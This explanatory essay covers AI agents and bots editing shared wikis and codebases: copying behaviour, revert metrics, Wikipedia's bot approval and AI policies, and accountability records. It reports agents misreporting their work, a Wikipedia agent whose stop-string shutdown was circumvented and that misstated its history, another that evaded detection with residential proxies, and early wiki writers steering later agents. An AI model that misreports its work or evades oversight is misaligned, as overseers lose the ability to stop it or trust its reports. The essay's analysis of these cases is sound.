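Linux kernel developers try never to change the interface that ordinary programs rely on, because they can't fix all those programs. They change interfaces inside the kernel freely, but whoever makes a change must also fix all the kernel code that uses the old version. This works because that code is in one repository, where a developer can search for every use and the compiler reports most of those they miss. Under the same rule, whoever renamed Carlo would have had to correct every chapter.

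An interface prevents only the mistakes its writers thought to cover. A plain list of functions and formats would prevent the mix-up between a list and a dictionary, but it would prevent the price cache problem only if it also stated that every price update must clear the cache.

### What agents did without any of this

In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied agents that had no style manual or index. In May and June 2026, AI agents that were being tested left thousands of notes on a small public wiki. Each agent worked for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through the wiki's pages.

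Excluding three human accounts, the record contains 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. The researchers concentrated on the 1,201 usernames with edits to at least one page about a test question. To study three choices, they reconstructed what each agent might have seen before writing. They could do this because there was little to look at besides the page itself and a feed of the latest edits across the wiki.

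An agent could start a new page or add to an existing one. When agents added to a page they hadn't edited before, 89% of the additions went to a page listed in the last 100 lines of the feed. A page that filled a fifth of those lines had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen. Once a page had a few authors, the number of agents who had already written there made no difference. In a simulation, each agent started a new page 26% of the time and otherwise added to the page on a random line of the feed. This was enough to make a few pages very busy, because each edit put a page back at the top of the feed. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% in the record.

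Agents built their usernames from pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces but only 256 distinct ones. If two of the last ten names contained "Scout", roughly two in ten newcomers used it too. Fashions changed within days, from "Watcher" on 17 June to "Scout" on 20 June. A simulation in which agents copied pieces from the last 30 names and invented a new piece 7% of the time produced 252 distinct pieces. The researchers had chosen the 7% partly to match the real count, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems.

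**How to write.** The researchers followed 17 conventions with two competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4", "relay" and "bridge", or "1,234" and "1234". The chance that an agent wrote form A was close to:

P(A) = m_A + (1 − m_A − m_B) × r

Here r is the share of form A among the uses already on the page. If the page has only form B, r is zero, and the agent still writes A with probability m_A, out of habit. Likewise, m_B is the probability that it writes B on a page that has only A.

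Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, so m_A is 0.05. For terms that agents had coined on the wiki, m_A and m_B added up to 0.09 on average, which would make m_B 0.04. If eight of the ten mentions on a page are "R4", the next agent writes "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 0.78. That is close to the 0.8 share already on the page, so the agent mostly follows existing usage.

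Habits such as capital letters and number formats were harder to shift, and their two values added up to 0.28 on average. The effect of the difference between 0.09 and 0.28 grows over time, so the first writers largely set the convention for terms that agents invent. Suppose each group of agents reads only what the previous group wrote, and the first group happens to use "R4" far more than agents would in the long run. Each new group keeps 91% of the excess, so 62% of it is left after five groups. With a habit, each group keeps 72%, and only 19% is left after five. On a real page the early notes also stay visible, so the first writers' influence should last even longer.

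### Why copying did not make the wiki uniform

The agents mostly copied whichever form was more common on the page. In 348 cases, that form differed from the more common one in the feed, and agents followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, one page mostly used "R4" and another "#4", depending on who had started it, but many pages still contained both. Two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages, and a simulation based on the copying rule gave a difference of 15 points.

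Copying the nearest text therefore produces local consistency but does much less for global consistency. The pages also became more consistent with each other because the feed influenced what agents wrote on new pages and because all the agents had similar habits. Agents built on the same model may well agree on capitalization across a whole codebase without any rule, but they can't rely on habit for the names of new functions or the steps of a new procedure, which matter more.

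The pages also had few links between them. When the agents stopped, the wiki had 3,769 pages but only 1,022 links, and 88% of the pages had no incoming link. An agent could find a page only through the feed or by guessing its name. Wikipedia's editors treat pages without incoming links as a fault and keep lists of these "orphans" so that volunteers can link to them. Agents may still be able to maintain an index, since nobody had asked these agents for one and none would have stayed long enough to benefit. Anthropic's agents worked from a map of theorems when they proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but a platform stored the map for them.

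De Marzo and colleagues can show only that the visible text predicted the next note, because the logs record what agents wrote but not what they read. Agents on the same page were often working on the same question, and its wording may have led them to the same words without any copying. That explanation is less likely for terms that agents had invented on the wiki, and those terms showed the strongest copying. The researchers measured forms of writing, so we can't tell from the results whether the answers on different pages agreed.

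But if the copying rule is right, it applies to more than style. De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone who writes on a page early can steer later agents without access to the models or their instructions. New procedures and claims about the right answer are the easiest to introduce this way, because agents have no existing habits that conflict with them. In a human group, some members usually remember how things were done before, but here every agent was new.

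A principal could use the same tendency by starting every new file from one template, so that the nearest text is already correct. The study did not test this, and agents might still follow whatever had been added below the template instead.

### Automatic checks and a very long proof

Automatic checks can enforce a rule across the whole artifact without anyone having to copy or remember it. A formatter rewrites every file of a program in one layout. A compiler can report a leftover use of a renamed function anywhere in the program. Wikidata's checks flag entries such as a person recorded as dying before they were born. Each check covers only what somebody has put into a rule, and a recent mathematical proof shows how much that can leave out.

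On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, written in Lean code, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code.

Nobody could have read the whole proof in a day, but a day was long enough to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified on 21 November that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as the Mathlib library defines it. Several independent programs had then checked the steps. Only Mathlib's definition still depended on human judgement, because a checker can't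 tell whether a formal statement means what people intend. Experts had examined that definition beforehand.

In this sense, the 17 million lines were as consistent as an artifact can be, but they were also more than a hundred times longer than necessary. Five days later, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a rewritten version with about 76,000 lines of code. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that both versions passed his checks and prove the same five theorems. Counting comments and blank lines, the compact version has 113,000 lines, about 1/150 the length of the original.

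Very little of the excess was unused code. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers had tried to shorten the original by automatically deleting everything the final theorems did not need. This would have removed only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6% of the original, and the rest built the tools for it. Because each piece had a purpose, no check would have rejected it, and shortening the proof required rewriting it.

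The length caused practical problems. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one. Jay reports that only one of the original's files contained a comment, so anyone who wanted to change it would have had little guidance. In ordinary software, where checks are weaker, excess code can also make the program inconsistent. For example, someone who fixes a bug in one of the three SQL packages that Cursor's agents wrote may not know about the other two.

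Length is easy to measure, so a project can add a rule about it, as the researchers who shared a repository of quantum programs did. But the shortest version isn't always the easiest to work with. Sernau's group also published an edition of the Riemann proof for human readers, with explanations and a guide to the files. Its code is about four times as long as the compact edition's.

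## When contributors undo each other's work, what does it mean and what stops it?

Contributors who dislike a convention, or anything else on a page, can undo it. On Wikipedia a revert takes one click, and the other editor can restore the text just as easily. If they keep undoing each other's changes, it is called an edit war. In the tests by Mediratta and colleagues, agents working in a codebase also sometimes overwrote code that another agent had just written, and some agents then put their own lines back.

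### How researchers find reverts

A program can find most reverts by checking whether a version of an article is identical to an earlier one. It does this by computing a hash for each version, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for different ones. If version 2 of an article about a village adds a sentence about garden societies, and version 3 has the same hash as version 1, then whoever saved version 3 reverted version 2.

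Looking for versions that exactly match an earlier one works in any language, but it misses partial reverts. An editor who removes two of three new sentences, or who removes all three and also corrects a comma, leaves a text that matches no earlier version. Some researchers therefore search edit summaries for words such as "revert". *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) cites an earlier comparison in which the methods agreed fairly well when predicting conflict between human editors.

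The method also finds many reverts that have little to do with a quarrel. DeDeo (2016), in *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia*, looked at nine contested days in February 2007 on the page about Hillary Clinton. Twelve reverts immediately followed a new edit. Six removed vandalism, five rejected material that a single editor had apparently added in good faith, and one was unclear.

A series of reverts is better evidence of a fight than a single revert. *Dynamics of Edit War Sequences in Wikipedia* (Chhabra, Kaur and Iyengar, 2020) defines an edit war as two or more back-and-forth reverts, and reports 96,734 of them in articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial. Almost half ended after two reverts, but 1,270 had ten or more, and the longest had 105. Of 33,142 wars in which every revert undid only the version just before it, 41% left the article exactly as it had been before the first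 revert.

### Measuring how contested an article is

To separate real disputes from cleaning up, Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, counted only mutual reverts, where each of two editors has reverted the other at least once. They weighted each pair by the number of edits that its less active member had made to the article. A vandal seldom makes many edits before an administrator steps in, so a pair with a vandal in it counts for little. Their measure of controversy is:

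M = E × (sum of the smaller edit counts of all mutually reverting pairs, without the top pair)

E is the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts. Leaving out the top pair keeps a feud between only two people from counting.

Suppose Ann has made 400 edits to an article, Ben 250, Carla 150 and Dan 5. Ann, Ben and Carla have all reverted one another, and Ann and Dan have reverted each other.

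- Ann and Ben would add 250, but they are the top pair and drop out.
- Ann and Carla add 150.
- Ben and Carla add 150.
- Ann and Dan add 5.

The sum is 305, and with four editors M is 4 × 305 = 1,220. Yasseri and colleagues treated an article as controversial if M was above 1,000, a threshold they chose by checking samples against human judgement.

In January 2010, about 12,000 of English Wikipedia's 3.2 million articles (0.4%) had an M above the threshold of 1,000, and fewer than 100 had an M above a million. In many of these articles, the five pairs of editors who fought most often accounted for more than half of M.

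Most of the controversial articles either settled down after one period of conflict or never did. A few alternated between edit wars and calm. In 44 articles on factual subjects, a new edit war began on average about 1,300 edits after the previous one. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that new editors kept arriving who were dissatisfied with what the previous group had agreed on.

### Would the measure notice short-lived agents?

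Agents may have very short edit histories. On the small wiki that De Marzo and colleagues studied, each username made between four and five edits on average. A measure that gives weight to experienced editors could easily miss a serious dispute between such accounts.

If four regular editors have each made 100 edits and have all reverted one another, they form six pairs. One pair drops out and the other five count for 100 each, so M is 4 × 500 = 2,000. Agents working for four principals could make the same 400 edits with a new username for each run.

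If every run makes one revert and ends, no two usernames revert each other, so M is zero however long the dispute lasts. If every run instead makes two edits and exchanges one revert with an opponent, there are 200 usernames in 100 pairs. Dropping one pair leaves a sum of 99 × 2 = 198, and M is 200 × 198 = 39,600, about twenty times the figure for the human editors. The low edit counts reduce what each pair adds from 100 to 2, but the measure goes wrong mainly because it treats every username as a different contributor.

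*The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* (2014) proposes a variant that adds up the reverts between each pair and ignores how many edits the two have made, which removes the advantage of experience. The variant still gives zero in the first case because it too counts only pairs who have reverted each other. Grouping the runs by principal before calculating M would solve the problem in both cases, if the records show whom each run worked for.

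### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia's bots have been undoing each other's edits for most of its history, and two groups of researchers have disagreed about what this means.

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. Bots averaged 185 such reverts on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German. Reverts between two bots tended to go in both directions, typically about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted years. The researchers concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

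The figure of 105 is less serious than it sounds, because bots make so many edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and the difference between the Portuguese and German bots disappeared once they allowed for how much each group edited. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers believed that Wikidata had since ended that conflict.

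Geiger and Halfaker, who had both edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, doubted that most reverts between bots were conflicts. They collected 561,936 cases from seven language editions of Wikipedia, up to 2016, in which one bot had reverted another in an article. Half of the reverts came more than two months after the edit they undid. In 94% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on the same article.

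One of their examples is a redirect to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article, adding spaces around the dash in its title. Within five hours, a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect, which still pointed to the old title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and another bot, DarknessBot, updated the redirect to match. This restored the redirect's earlier version, so DarknessBot had technically reverted Xqbot. But both bots were running the same code and doing the same job, so any disagreement was between the two editors who had renamed the article.

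Geiger and Halfaker then sorted the reverts by the bots' edit summaries, using more than 60 patterns and checking random samples by hand. Repairs to redirects and language links made up 96% of the total. Known fights, reverts that the bot had labelled as reverts, and cases the researchers could not classify made up 3.5%, so they put conflict at no more than 4%. When they counted only cases where the same two bots had met more than once on the same page, with less than 180 days between edit and revert, 3,007 reverts remained, or about 0.5%.

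The two studies also seem to contradict each other on whether bots revert back, probably because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at one article at a time. If two link bots correct each other on hundreds of articles, but never twice on the same one, the first method counts many reciprocal reverts and the second counts none.

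Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger case because they looked up what the bots were doing. Their percentages depend on the summaries that owners programmed their bots to write, and on their own judgement of what counts as conflict. They also used hashes to find reverts, so they could have missed conflicts in which bots only partly reverted each other.

### Telling a fight from maintenance

Addbot would be the most aggressive bot in the record if we judged by number of reverts. In March 2013, it undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days, removing old language links that Wikidata had replaced. Volunteers had approved the job beforehand, and nobody raised a major objection.

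Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other only 41 times, but that was a real conflict. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematicians and wrote each link in a long form, `[[Xenocrates|Xenocrates]]`. FrescoBot shortened such links to `[[Xenocrates]]`, which looks the same to readers. FrescoBot ran every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. The bots' owners had no real disagreement, and Mathbot's owner fixed the problem once somebody pointed it out.

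A third case began with a bug in CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies to references whose links no longer worked. In July 2016, it instead deleted part of the reference on 15 pages. AnomieBOT repaired the references, CyberBot II broke them again, and the two bots made 396 reverts, including 41 on one page in four days. CyberBot II still labeled its edits as rescuing sources, so anyone who relied on its edit summaries would have misread what was happening.

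A revert count alone therefore isn't enough to tell a fight from maintenance. If a program raised an alarm at every revert between bots, about one alarm in 187 would be a probable conflict, by the narrower estimate. Looking for reverts that go both ways on the same page within a short time helps, but it can still mislead. For example, some bots add a notice whenever an administrator locks a page and others remove it when the lock expires, so on a page that administrators lock often, the bots can appear to be in a long conflict.

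These cases differ in whether anything besides the other editor's edit had changed between one revert and the next. A person had renamed an article before DarknessBot's edit, and Wikidata had taken over the links before Addbot's. But when Mathbot restored a link, the only change was that FrescoBot had shortened it. The hashes don't show this difference, so somebody has to record why each edit was made or be able to find out.

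Sometimes contributors undo each other's work because only one of them has received new instructions. After Wikipedians decided to rename a category of video games, an administrator passed the decision on to Cydebot but forgot to update a page that RussBot relied on. Cydebot moved the articles to the new category, RussBot moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's owner noticed and corrected the page. AI agents could easily undo each other's work in the same way if their principals update their instructions at different times.

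### A limit on reverts

Wikipedia's best-known remedy is the three-revert rule. Under the site's edit warring policy, nobody may make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Partial reverts and reverts of different passages all count. Several reverts in a row count as one if nobody else edited in between. Administrators usually block a first offender for 24 hours, and they can also act against somebody who stays below the limit or waits until just after the 24 hours are up to revert again. The policy exempts some reverts, such as the removal of obvious vandalism or of unsourced attacks on living people. On especially contentious topics, the limit can be one revert or none.

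In early 2005, an administrator blocked the long-time Wikipedia editor Steve Rubenstein and his opponent after an edit war over the article "Race". *Three-revert rule* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Signpost, describes the debate that followed over whether the rule covered any three reverts or only reverts of the same content. The narrower version would let an editor revert the introduction three times and then move on to the next section.

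Suppose A adds a sentence and B removes it, which is B's first revert. Each can revert three times, so if they keep taking turns, B runs out first and A's sentence stays for the rest of the day. But if C agrees with B, their side has six reverts to A's three, and A has to give way. The rule in effect favours the side with more people, which gives some protection against one stubborn editor but has little to do with who is right.

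The three-revert limit applies to each person, not each account, because otherwise an editor could get three more reverts by opening a second account. Some editors probably try this anyway. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics of Disagreement*, analysed 4.7 million reverts in 13 language editions. After one editor reverted another, a third editor reverted the first one within a day more often than chance would explain. These defenders were usually less experienced than either of the other two. They may have been bold newcomers, but the researchers noted that some could have been second accounts of the editors they were defending.

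There is little evidence on how well the rule works, as none of these studies compares similar articles with and without it. The 2016 study found that editors did not tend to revert several different people in quick succession. The rule discourages this, but most people might not do it anyway. DeDeo found long runs of reverts even in otherwise calm periods, and some of them probably broke the rule. Wikipedia's software does not detect violations automatically, so enforcement depends on somebody noticing them.

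### Who moves next

"Bold, revert, discuss" is widely cited advice on Wikipedia about the order in which editors should act. Editor A makes a change without asking first. If editor B objects, B reverts it. A then takes the change to the Talk page instead of restoring it, and the earlier version stays until they agree.

This makes changes easy to try, since nobody needs permission, and easy to reject. It also favors the earlier version. If A and B never agree, the earlier version stays even if B has persuaded nobody, whereas under the three-revert rule alone A's version could have stayed.

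None of the studies compares disputes in which editors followed this advice with disputes in which they didn't. The evidence on discussion in general is not encouraging. Yasseri and colleagues found that controversial articles on English Wikipedia had longer Talk pages, and saw no sign that discussion calmed the disputes. In the debates they read, the better argument rarely decided the outcome. They usually ended because outsiders intervened, people were exhausted, or one side clearly had more supporters. However, the disputes may have caused the discussion, as in the earlier studies of Talk pages.

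Rudas, Surányi and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and coping with extremism in an online collaborative environment*, also found more discussion where there was more controversy. They then built a simulation of how editors reach agreement. Each editor's opinion and the article's slant are numbers between 0 and 1. If the article is close enough to an editor's opinion, the editor leaves it alone and their opinion shifts towards it. Otherwise, the editor changes the article to bring it closer to their opinion.

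In one version of the simulation, an editor accepts an article within 0.15 of their own opinion, and every move covers 70% of the distance between the two. If the article is at 0.8, an editor at 0.2 pulls it to 0.38. An editor at 0.3 then accepts it, and their opinion shifts to about 0.36. After enough of these steps, everyone may be satisfied. Banning editors with extreme views mostly delayed agreement, because it held up the exchanges that brought opinions together. This result comes from simulated editors and depends on the assumption that reading an acceptable article changes an editor's mind.

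An agent's aim may stay fixed because its principal's request doesn't change. Suppose two agents have fixed positions of 0.2 and 0.8. The first accepts an article anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35, and the second accepts one from 0.65 to 0.95. No version satisfies both, so under the simulation's rules they would keep moving the article back and forth forever.

### Locking the page

Administrators can also protect a page, which restricts who may edit it. Protection usually shuts out people who have no account, a new account or few edits. It is cruder than a revert limit because it also stops people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

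DeDeo tested whether protection makes a lasting difference on 62 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages. He used a statistical model to divide each page's history into more and less contested periods, based only on the order of reverts and other edits. Reverts were about 2.5 times as common in the more contested periods. The periods lasted 190 days on average, so a page that became contested tended to stay that way for months.

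Administrators tightened or loosened the protection of these pages 1,545 times. Only 136 of these changes (9%) came within ten edits of a switch between periods. Chance alone would have produced about 35, so protection probably has a small effect. When tighter protection coincided with a switch, the page became calmer, as intended, 80% of the time.

These figures describe long-term patterns. A lock still stops the people it shuts out for as long as it lasts, which may be all an administrator wants. Administrators also tend to lock pages when trouble is already growing, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without the lock. The 62 pages were also exceptionally busy and may not be typical of the rest.

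Troublemakers don't seem to explain the contested periods either. DeDeo identified editors whom administrators had blocked unusually often for how much they edited. One of these editors was the most active person around 212 of the 710 switches to a contested period, close to the 208 expected by chance. If troublemakers aren't the cause, blocking one person may end an edit war without making the page calmer over the following months.

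### Bringing in more people

Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, two editors who can't settle a dispute should ask for a third opinion or invite comments from the wider community. If one editor keeps reverting, the other can report them to the administrators, who normally may not use their powers in disputes they are part of. The hardest cases can go to the Arbitration Committee, a group of volunteers who act as a kind of supreme court. At each stage, more people with no stake in the dispute take part.

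In a second dispute about Mathbot, other bots kept replacing links in its lists. The links led to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which help readers choose between articles with similar names. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, but Mathbot's owner argued that mathematicians needed them as an index and that the other bots should make an exception.

The argument began on the owner's discussion page, moved to the page for editors of mathematics articles, and ended in a widely advertised discussion with an informal vote. It took two months and 17,500 words, and some of it became personal. The participants agreed on a solution that two bots reverting each other would never have reached. Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists, with the additional links, in the mathematicians' own workspace.

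Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every bot conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, though the FrescoBot case took more than two years. This is good evidence that the system can deal with bots, whose owners answered messages. It doesn't show how often wider discussion settles disputes between people, or how many editors give up.

### What a revert limit for agents would need

Agents would probably need a limit on reverts that software enforces. Wikipedia can rely on people to notice edit wars because most are slow enough, but two agents could make dozens of reverts before anybody looked. Neither Mediratta and colleagues nor the developers of the large agent teams report testing such a limit, so any design has to be based on the rules for people and the cases involving bots.

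The limit on reverts should apply to the principal, much as Wikipedia's applies to the person, because if each run has its own username, each new run would get a new allowance. Tsvetkova and colleagues similarly treated all of one owner's bots as a single contributor, and Geiger and Halfaker argue that a bot and its developer should be studied as one unit. Counting by brand would wrongly lump together everyone who uses the same company's agents.

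Reverts between agents with the same principal should also count. The 16 agents that wrote Carlini's compiler all worked for him, but they still overwrote each other's fixes when they got stuck on the same bug.

To detect reversals, the software could store a hash of each function after every change, in a log that outlasts the individual runs. Comparing hashes of the entire codebase would catch very few reversals, since some other file will usually have changed in the meantime. Suppose one run writes `names.sort(key=str.lower)`, a second replaces it with `names.sort(reverse=descending)`, and a third restores the first line. The function's hash will then match the one logged after the first change, so the software can detect the reversal even though three different runs made the changes.

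Agents may also write the same thing in different words, and then no hash will match. Tests could catch some of these cases. If the test for ignoring capitals passes, fails, passes and fails again, agents are probably undoing each other's work to meet two conflicting requests, even if the code is different each time. This works only if the first agent's test stays in the project and later agents can't delete it.

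A daily limit on reverts would suit agents badly. Mathbot and FrescoBot averaged between one and two reverts a month and would never have reached it. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II made about ten a day on their worst page and would have reached it on the first day. Agents that work in minutes could use up a daily allowance almost at once and start again the next morning. It would be better to count how often a function returns to an earlier state until somebody settles the matter, however long that takes.

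The software should still allow a return to an earlier state if something else has changed. For example, agents that switch a feature off, on and off again at a company's request are doing maintenance. To recognise such cases, the software needs a record of the request or decision behind each change. An agent could give a false reason or misunderstand its instructions, as CyberBot II's summaries show, so the reason should link to something that other people can check.

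Once agents have changed a function back and forth two or three times, the software could block further changes to it and leave the rest of the codebase open. Following Wikipedia's "bold, revert, discuss" practice, it would restore the version from before the dispute. But if the first change closed a security hole, restoring the earlier version would reopen it. The codebase would need an exemption for urgent repairs, like Wikipedia's for libel. A person would have to confirm each use of the exemption, because otherwise any agent could claim that its own change was urgent.

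The dispute then has to go to someone who can decide it. In a project with maintainers, that would be the maintainer of the disputed code, who should receive both requests, both versions and the test results. If no version can satisfy both principals, the maintainer has to choose between them or offer each a separate option, as Wikipedians did for Mathbot.

The decision also needs to be recorded where the next agent will read it, preferably beside the code. Edit wars on Wikipedia may restart when editors arrive who took no part in the last agreement, and an agent with no memory of earlier runs is in that position every time it starts.

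## Who answers for an edit that a machine made?

A revert limit that counts by principal works only if the log shows whom each agent works for. An agent is a poor substitute for its principal, because once its run ends it can't answer questions or repair mistakes. English Wikipedia has dealt with a simpler version of this problem since about 2004, when volunteers set up the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of programmers and other editors that decides which bots may run.

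### How Wikipedia approves a bot

The 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy holds bots to a higher standard than people because bots can edit much faster, editors look less closely at each bot edit, and a faulty bot can do severe damage. Each bot therefore has an account separate from its operator's, with a name that marks it as automated. Its user page must identify the operator, who remains responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage.

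Under the policy, a bot's account counts as an alternative account of its operator. This fits Geiger and Halfaker's view that a bot and its developer should be studied as one unit. For example, when CyberBot II began breaking references, editors complained to its developer, who switched it off, fixed the bug and posted a short explanation.

An operator applies for one task at a time. The application describes exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that other editors want it done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of work. A member of the group then usually approves a short trial, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and corrects its mistakes. Anyone may comment before the group decides. A completely new task usually needs a new application.

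Once approved, a bot should edit slowly enough for people to review its work, and no more than 20 times a minute without explicit permission. Its edit summaries must be informative. The operator has to answer questions promptly and on a wiki page, so that nobody needs an account on another site to complain. The group can withdraw its approval if the operator doesn't respond. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task. English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators when Geiger and Halfaker wrote in 2017.

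Some bots make edits at other users' request, like an agent with many principals. The public record must then show which user asked for the edit, and the bot must verify that user by a method that is hard to fake, such as a wiki login. The rule that only an administrator may run a bot with administrator's powers would also suit agents, since it prevents anyone from using a bot to do things they may not do themselves.

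### Addbot's application

On 14 February 2013 Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia's German association, applied to have Addbot remove the language links that Wikidata had made redundant. It was the 32nd task he had requested for the bot. Under the application, Addbot would check whether Wikidata had an entry for each article, find the links stored there and delete those links from the article, leaving any that Wikidata lacked.

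Members of the Bot Approvals Group discussed the request and approved a full run within two days. Shoreland also obtained approval from Wikidata and other language editions, and one global approval covered the editions too small to have their own process. He set up a public page showing which editions had agreed and when the bot would run on each.

During its run that March, Addbot undid about five edits a minute. Two days of discussion were enough for a job of this size because the bot did the same thing each time.

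Agents seldom do such uniform work. The bot policy bars unsupervised bots from most changes that depend on context, including corrections of spelling and grammar, because nobody can foresee every case in which the change would be wrong, such as when a misspelling is part of a quotation. The approval system has therefore worked partly by excluding work that requires judgement, which is the work agents are mainly useful for.

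### An agent without an operator's page

In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began creating Wikipedia articles, including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI writing and raised the matter on 6 March. The account replied that it was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. It added to its user page that it took responsibility for checking the accuracy and sources of its content.

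Nobody can hold an agent to such a promise after its operator switches it off. ForkLog reports that Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer, blocked the account because it was an unregistered bot. Gizmodo quotes a later blog post in which the agent called the block fair because it had never applied for approval. The bot policy let Wikipedia stop the agent without first deciding whether its articles were good.

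Finding the person behind the agent was harder. When Lebleu asked what the account was for, its answer included the full name of its alleged operator. Editors could not tell whether the name was correct, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing a user's identity. Editors had also posted a string of characters that makes Claude-based systems stop. The string worked the first time but not the second, and one editor found from the agent's public code that the operator had changed the program in between. So a person was maintaining the agent while editors were questioning it.

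On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from ordinary homes. An administrator blocked that account too.

### Current rules on AI contributions

The next day English Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule on text, which Lebleu had proposed. The previous guideline had banned only writing new articles from scratch with language models, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the new rule's main provision, that using language models "to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", apart from listed exceptions. One exception lets editors ask a model for improvements to their own writing and use some of them after checking them, as long as the model adds no content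 of its own. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* lists translation as another. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* records that English Wikipedia had already banned AI-generated images and the use of generative AI in Talk page discussions by the end of 2025.

The German edition went further and adopted a comprehensive ban, with almost two thirds of voters in favour. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (June 2026), Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales also opposed letting AI edit directly, but thought agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss.

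The March rule covers text, whoever posts it, while the older bot policy covers any process that edits without further human decisions after its launch, whatever its speed. That definition describes an autonomous agent well, but an agent is hard to notice when it edits at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did. Some editors doubt that the bot policy is enough, because they are used to recognising bots by their speed and volume.

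The Linux kernel accepts code written with AI help if a person answers for it. Every change to the kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the sender certifies that they have the right to contribute it. The kernel's guidelines for AI coding assistants forbid agents to add this line. A human has to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility, and an "Assisted-by" line should name the agent and the model version. Without the usual email addresses, a change might end like this:

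```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4.8
Signed-off-by: Ann Miller
Signed-off-by: Ben Novak
```

Ann submitted the change, and Ben is the maintainer who passed it on.

Other projects have less formal rules. OpenWrt is an operating system for internet routers, and its forum thread *Can we ban AI for creating Wiki pages?* contains an AI policy that prohibits AI content "without human oversight". Under the policy, contributors should also put "[AI-Generated]" in the comment on a wiki edit.

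It isn't always clear what taking responsibility involves. In May 2026, developers of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, debated a draft policy under which contributors were expected to be responsible for any code they published (*doc: add an AI contribution policy*, 2026). One reviewer objected that nobody had explained the word "responsible", and the phrase disappeared from the draft. For Wikipedia's bot operators, being responsible means answering questions and repairing damage, and they lose their approval if they don't.

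### What a record has to show

Suppose an agent changes a village's population from 235 to 310, and the new figure is wrong. The source may have been wrong, the request may have been badly worded, or the model may have misread a table. Each cause requires a different repair, so the record of the edit must include enough detail to show which one occurred.

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ann, confirmed by her login | Shows who must answer questions and repair damage |
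| Model and version | The exact release that ran | Finds other edits that may have the same fault |
| Instructions | "Update populations from the district register" | Separates a bad request from a good one carried out badly |
| Sources | The register as the agent read it on 3 May | Lets others check the figure and find edits that relied on the same page |
| Approver | Ben, with the version he approved | Shows who let the edit in and what they saw |

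The approver's entry has to identify the exact version approved, for example by its hash, because an agent could change the text after Ben has looked at it. The kernel's three lines record the model, the approver and usually the principal, but not the instructions or sources.

It also matters who writes each entry. CyberBot II's developer wrote its summary, "Rescuing 1 sources", in advance, and the program attached it whether or not the rescue worked. An agent writes a new summary for each edit. This may be more specific, but it is still only the agent's own description of its work. One agent in CooperBench, for example, reported work that was missing from the merged code.

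TomWikiAssist's account of itself has a similar weakness. According to its blog, it had been editing for weeks before anyone objected, but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the first week of March, only days before the objection. Wikipedia's software records the time of every edit, so anyone can check which is right.

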